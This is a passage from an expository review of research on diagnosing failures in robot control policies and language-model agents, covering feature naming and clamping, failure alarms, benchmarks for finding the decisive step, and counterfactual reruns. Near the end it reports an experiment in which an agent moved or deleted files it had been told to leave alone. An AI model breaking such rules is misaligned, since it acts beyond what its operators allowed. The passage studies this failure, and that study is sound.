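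$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings where the concept is true}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings where the concept is true}}{\text{all cases where it is true}}$$

Suppose a feature fires 100 times, and in 93 of them the gripper is about to close. If the gripper is about to close in 600 cases overall, the feature's precision for that concept is 0.93 and its recall is 0.155. MIND requires a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings, so the concept qualifies as a name for the feature. If several concepts qualify, MIND uses the one with the highest recall.

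The name then has to meet the same standards on new episodes. The feature must fire in at least five of them, with no more than half its firings in any one episode. For OpenVLA, the new episodes had different starting positions or came from a task that MIND had not used. Single neurons, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA yielded no names that held up on new episodes, so the rule is selective.

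When a named feature fires, its concept is probably true. But the standard for recall is low, so a feature can qualify even if it stays off in 95 percent of the cases where its concept is true. A feature that is off may therefore be little evidence that its concept is false.

### Clamping a feature

Naming a feature after a concept establishes only that the two occur together. To test whether the policy acts through the feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it, fixing its strength at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the arm then moved in the named direction on 92% to 100% of steps, up from 0% to 25%. Clamping other features or pushing in a random direction never raised this share by more than 8 percentage points. The other two concepts both involved downward movement, and their shares rose from about 35%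 to 68% and 54%.

The fourteen concepts cover seven kinds of movement, with some tested in several sets of tasks, and none of them is closing the gripper. The clamp is also much stronger than anything that occurs in normal operation, so it shows that a feature can move the arm but doesn't show that the feature caused a particular movement.

Switching features off tests this more directly, as in the edited CoinRun network. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) switched off one OpenVLA feature at a time. Switching off features whose activity changed at key moments of the arm's motion lowered the success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 percent on average, while switching off randomly chosen features did not lower it. In π0.5, another policy, they found that switching off single features in the part that processes images and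 language made almost no difference. They suggest that changing π0.5's behaviour may require editing several features together.

In π0.5, MIND's clamp on a feature named for movement in one direction made that movement rarer, cutting its share of steps from 0.36 to 0.06. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in activation directions they had fitted to the labels by supervised learning, and conclude that it comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The name may still correctly describe when the feature is on, but the feature's effect is the opposite of what the name suggests.

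### An early decision or a misjudged position

Ahmed and colleagues use the example of the gripper that closes short of the bowl. If the feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, the policy is about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as within reach. They interpret this as an early decision. If the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, "gripper near the bowl" should also be on, even though the gripper isn't there yet. Checking both features would separate bad decisions from bad recognition within a single attempt, whereas the regrets that Hüyük and colleagues defined are averages over many attempts.

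The naming rule can make these two failures hard to tell apart. A feature is named "near the bowl" only if the gripper is near the bowl at least 90 percent of the times the feature fires. If the policy often misjudges the distance, the feature that carries the mistaken estimate may fail this test and go unnamed. The record would then show "closing next" without "near the bowl", and a misjudged position would look like an early decision.

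A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by replaying the attempt and suppressing the closing feature for a few steps. If the arm then reaches the bowl and grasps it, the policy was closing too early. If the arm stops in the same place, the policy's position estimate was probably wrong.

### What the alarm explains

MIND also raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is on, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on for, and how often it has recently switched. A formula fitted to past successes and failures combines these numbers z into a score s, which splits exactly into parts:

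$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

The bars mark averages over successful attempts. Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is on half the time in successful attempts, but has not come on at all in this one. It adds −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5. If "closing next" has a weight of 2 and is on 90 percent of the time instead of 40, it adds 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0. Together they account for the whole rise of 2.5.

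The split is exact, but it explains only the alarm, which forecasts failure and does not move the arm. Maps of the critic in CoinRun had the same limitation. In this invented example, the missing grasp accounts for 60 percent of the alarm, but "bowl grasped" will stay off whenever the gripper misses the bowl, so the split doesn't show why it missed. The weights are also ambiguous, as they were with the coin and the wall, because if "grasped" and "lifted" nearly always occur together, training can divide the credit between them in different ways.

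In a real OpenVLA failure with a black bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30 percent of the evidence and a forward movement 13 percent. The largest share, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, and this inactivity does not identify any particular concept.

The table compares MIND with an alarm that uses the raw activations. Each score is the probability that a failed attempt ranks above a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Spatial, Object and Goal are sets of simulated tasks. The last column shows how often a language model identified the type of failure from MIND's record.

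| Policy and tasks | Raw activations | Named features | Failure type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 | 0.991 | 33% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 4 of 10 |

The difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. At the alarm threshold MIND used, however, the named features caught 99 percent of these failures with 3 percent false alarms, while the raw activations caught 95 percent with 6 percent false alarms. This alarm used decision trees, so the exact split above does not apply to it. On the real robot, the scores were not reliably better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped each failing attempt about two seconds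 after it went wrong.

Detecting a failure was much easier than identifying it. On OpenVLA, the language model named the right failure type in 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model was not the main obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which does not cover the phases that distinguish some failures. The types also describe what happened, such as the robot never grasping a lid or failing to place it, so these scores don't measure whether MIND can tell an early decision from a misjudged position.

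### When the dictionary has no feature for something

A concept can be missing from MIND's record even though the network represents it. On the real robot, simple classifiers trained with labels could detect every listed concept from π0.5's activations, but in the part of the network that processes images and language, the dictionary identified only 14 concepts for the pot task and six for the cups. The features also didn't explain about a fifth of the variation in OpenVLA's activations on the Spatial tasks.

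The small part of a policy's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with their autoencoders' reconstructions and ran the policy. At one layer, the reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. They think small errors made the policy choose the wrong movements and then built up. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95 percent in the same test. MIND doesn't change the activations while it monitors, so it does not cause such failures, but its dictionary could miss the detail that explains why a policy failed.

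### General or memorised features

The names MIND gives to features are useful only if the features keep their meaning in new situations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that few do. They classed between 89 and 99.6 percent of features in π0.5 and OpenVLA as memorised, meaning tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. The memorised share was lowest for a version of π0.5 trained on a large and varied collection of real-world demonstrations.

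Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame before fitting their main autoencoders, which can hide a signal about the next action among hundreds of image patches. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide some support for this argument in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They ran π0.5 on reconstructed activations and got 81 percent success when the autoencoder handled each action token separately, but 3 percent when it used their average. Averaging made almost no difference to another policy, SmolVLA. Swann and colleagues also tried treating tokens separately, though they still merged the image patches, and found fewer than ten general features per layer.

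The way they classified features also affects the count. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to them. For π0.5 and OpenVLA on simulated tasks, it was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

Here o is the average number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes where it is active, a is its average peak strength and ℓ is the share of the episode it stays on for. One feature marked the arm's starting position in 73 percent of episodes. It came on once each time, so its probability of being general was only about 0.27 and it counted as memorised. Even a feature that came on once in every episode, as one for "bowl grasped" easily could, would get about 0.38, ignoring strength and duration. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably undercounts general features.

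The two sets of results are closer than the dispute suggests. In each set of OpenVLA tasks, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features, or about 0.4 percent, kept their names when tested from new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45 percent of OpenVLA's features as general. A few dozen reliable features may be enough for a monitor, even if most of the dictionary is useless to it. Some of the remaining features may respond to things that are not on MIND's list, so they are not necessarily memorised.

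A feature's name can also hold on new episodes for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in training, so a feature named "near the bowl" might really mark the place where the bowl normally stands. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task on a real arm, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and replayed the activations in two late layers. The arm went to the old location in all 50 trials. Without the replay, it went to the object, so the policy could use the new position. However, the late layers may just contain a movement that earlier layers have already computed. Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to 13 centimetres in their simulated π0.5 tests, and many names still held, which is some evidence that those features follow the objects.

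## Language-model agents: finding the step where a run went wrong

The agents in this section are large language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a simulator. At each step the model writes a message or a command, and the text that comes back is its next observation. Earlier steps usually stay in the model's prompt, so a fact from ten steps ago is still part of its input, whereas a buzzsaw in CoinRun is no longer in the agent's input once it leaves the image. But language-model agents also choose much of what they observe, and an agent that never opens a file doesn't see its contents.

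Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that repairing a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent can also deliver a wrong answer without any error message. Researchers therefore usually try to find the step where the run went wrong before asking which of the five causes applies there.

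### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

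In an invented example, an agent has to order 12 chairs if the total is no more than 1,000 euros.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens a price list: 80 euros per chair, or 70 for ten or more |
| 2 | It notes a price of 80 euros |
| 3 | It looks up the delivery charge, which is 50 euros |
| 4 | It calculates 12 × 80 + 50 = 1,010 |
| 5 | It reports that the order is over budget |

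The correct total is 890 euros. The failure becomes visible at step 5, but that step follows correctly from the total in step 4. Using the right price in step 4 would also have made the run succeed, so step 2 is decisive only because it came earlier.

The definition is imprecise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues leave everything before the correction unchanged and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent makes a harmless mistake at step 1 and an unrelated mistake at step 4 that makes the run fail. If the adjustments may also repair step 4, correcting step 1 will appear to make the run succeed. A language model's output also varies between attempts, so a correction may lead to success in only six of ten repeats.

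### The Who&When benchmark

To test whether a language model could find the decisive step, Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the logs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and the runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose runs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they settled some disagreements about these cases only through discussion. An automatic method that chooses a different step from the labelled one may therefore still have chosen a defensible one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by treating the task as having several valid perspectives.

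The 2025 study tried three procedures, mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. In the first, the judge read the whole log at once and named a step. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first apparent mistake. In the third, it used binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake until one step was left. The table shows how often the judge named the exact step, with and without access to the correct answer to the team's task.

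| Procedure | Automatic teams, answer given (%) | Automatic teams, no answer (%) | Magentic-One, answer given (%) | Magentic-One, no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Without the answer, every procedure did worse than random choice at finding the step where the run went wrong on the automatic teams. Going step by step had the best overall average, 14.2 percent. Reading the whole log was better for naming the responsible agent (53.5 percent) and for getting close to the labeled step, coming within five steps of it in 43 percent of Magentic-One runs.

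One early misjudgment can make either of the other two procedures fail. A step-by-step judge stops at its first false alarm, and binary search can't recover after choosing the wrong half. Binary search of a 128-step log takes seven such choices. A judge that gets each one right 80 percent of the time would find the faulty step in about 21 percent of logs (0.8⁷).

### Higher scores in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7 percent accuracy on the same 184 logs, which seems to be the best published result on the full set. It uses a language model to link each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Leaving these links out of the final judgment lowered accuracy to 40.2 percent. For runs of 33 to 130 steps, the full method found the exact step only 17.2 percent of the time.

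DeFA scored much higher, 80.3 percent, on 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers produced 12,326 failed runs by injecting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed. The labels therefore come from an intervention rather than an expert's opinion, but the injected errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons.

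Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs from one agent system. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all of them. In 310 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Judges fine-tuned on these labels were at least 99.7 percent accurate, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. High scores on injected errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose natural ones.

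*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without labels for the decisive step. The difficulty is that later steps often look worse than the original mistake. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps trying to recover.

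SOAP passes each step through a separate language model and records its internal features. Most steps even in failed runs are ordinary, so the common patterns in these features mainly describe ordinary steps. A step gets a high error score S if its features contain little of a selected group of patterns. SOAP then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they seem to depend on:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\, \frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\, S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

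The weight w is the share of the model's attention that a later step t gives to an earlier step i. The setting γ controls how much of the score goes back to earlier steps.

Suppose three steps have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 2.4, so the last looks worst. The second step can depend only on the first, so that dependence has a weight of 1. The third step depends on the first with a weight of 0.9 and on the second with a weight of 0.1. With γ at 0.6, the new scores are about 3.0, 2.4 and 2.4, and SOAP selects the first step.

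With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6 percent of test runs from the automatic teams and 34.5 percent of those from Magentic-One. The best competing method with the same model reached 39.7 and 21.8 percent. Each Magentic-One test used only half of the 58 runs, so 34.5 percent is about ten runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose settings such as γ using labels from a separate fifth of the runs, so the method still needed some labels. SOAP's score marks a step as unusual but does not identify what went wrong there.

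### A correct source, used wrongly

In one Who&When run that Deng and colleagues describe, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. An earlier step had retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. The agent left that film out, included the one just below it, and counted five shared films instead of six. The information was in its observation, so a better search would not have helped.

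*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example. A program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The paper's method selects pairs of steps where one seems to depend on the other and checks whether the later step used the earlier one faithfully. These checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of runs where the paper measured their effect. Mapping the dependencies without these checks had mixed results.

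### Solutions left in plain view

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use helpful information they did not expect. They placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment and measured how often the solution appeared in an observation and how often the agent opened, ran or requested it.

In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

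| Tasks | Model | Solution appeared (% of runs) | Agent followed it up (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

The agents could have used the solutions. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95 percent of Terminal-Bench runs and completed 81.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 55.9 percent when the file was there without that instruction. In other runs, when the file first appeared, they only asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised the share of runs in which it followed up the solution from 37.1 to 53.3 percent.

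The agents may have avoided the file because using it seemed like cheating or a trap. A language model that classified the agents' written reasoning found no case of suspicion, and in at most 4.9 percent of the runs without follow-up did the agent state a preference for its own approach. More often, the reasoning never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. An agent could avoid the file without writing down why, so this doesn't fully rule out the objection. But when the solution was in a file called "README.md", which agents routinely open, gpt-oss-120b followed it up about as often (37.5 percent).

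In Terminal-Bench runs where the solution appeared, gpt-oss-120b followed it up 18 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 46 percent at its highest. On SWE-Bench, adding a file-editing tool made agents complete more tasks but follow up the solution less often.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that tool outputs in training nearly always fit the agent's plan, so the agent learns to look for what it expects and has little reason to respond to anything else. Similarly, the CoinRun agent was trained on levels where the coin was always beside the wall. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and three attempts to train agents to follow up on unexpected discoveries did not work.

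Developers trained some of these agents partly with reinforcement learning. Engländer and colleagues note that developers teach language models to use tools through both supervised and reinforcement learning, citing reports on gpt-oss and GLM. They also tested versions of Cohere's Command A model that they had fine-tuned by rejection sampling, which selects good attempts and trains the model to imitate them. None of the experiments in this section used reinforcement learning to train an agent on the tasks it failed, so they can't link a failure to a particular reward.

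### Computed, seen and chosen

Planted solutions are artificial, but *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also left information unused in more ordinary work. The agents answered multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Some received the program's report directly, while others received a table of contents and had to open the sections they wanted.

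PHREEQC always produces the same result from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check where each answer went wrong without asking a person or a language model to judge. For questions with numerical answers, they measured how often the agent computed the correct value, how often that value then appeared in its observations, and how often the agent chose it once it had appeared. The product of these rates is the share of runs in which the agent saw the correct value and answered with it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

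| How the agent got the report | Computed (%) | Appeared, if computed (%) | Chosen, if it appeared (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 59.8 |
| Table of contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 46.7 |
| Same, told to round correctly | 66.4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 48.2 |
| Same, told to answer from the report | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 59.5 |

When given a table of contents, GPT-5.2 did not open the report in 60 percent of runs. It usually read a file it had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one run by GPT-5.1, the report listed a pH of 2.751, while the agent's file showed 2.75065. The agent truncated the file's value to 2.750 and chose the wrong option.

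Telling agents to answer from the report almost eliminated this mistake, while telling them to round correctly made no real difference. This points to their choice of source as the cause rather than poor arithmetic, although the mistake looks like a rounding error from the log alone.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues also stopped 131 GPT-5.2 runs just after the first successful simulation. They continued each run from that point separately with each form of delivery, and repeated this three times. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with the report delivered directly and 61.8 percent with the table of contents. The simulation was identical in both cases, so the form of delivery must have caused the difference.

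### When written reasoning affects the action

Many logs include reasoning that the agent wrote before acting, which can look like an explanation of the action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the role of this reasoning in a small file system where agents had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Messages reported that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt.

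Qwen3-8B broke the rule about locks in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason in writing, and in between 1.4 and 2.3 percent when it did. The prompt contained the necessary information in both cases, so including it was not enough to ensure that the model followed the rule.

Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value. The agent followed this reasoning even when it contradicted the actual history, which shows that the written reasoning affected the agent's actions in this setting. Mouseli and Moayedi caution that in other settings it may describe a decision without causing it, so a plausible explanation in a log still needs a test of this kind.

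Old notes could also mislead an agent. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a message announced a change that locked it. The model still moved the file in 31 of these cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it.

### Rerunning the agent from a saved point

A log records what an agent received, but not what it used. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), six models looked up the same information in patient records. When the researchers changed the records, the models differed widely in how well they adjusted their answers, with the best scoring 0.273 and GPT-5.4 scoring 0.050.

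In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue that researchers should test claims about an agent's history by running the agent again. In the chair example, researchers could restore the run just after step 2, change the noted price from 80 to 70 euros, and let the agent continue. Because the agent's replies vary, they would repeat this many times and compare the results with runs that continue from the unedited note.

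Restoring a run exactly can be harder than in Procgen, where a seed fixes the level. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Copies restored from the saved states differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position as well removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error, because copies restored from the same state always agreed.

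Editing the history also doesn't undo what the agent did to its environment. If the agent deleted a file by mistake, removing that step from the log leaves the file missing, and the agent continues from a situation that could not have occurred. To measure the mistake's full effect, researchers have to restart the run from a point before the deletion.
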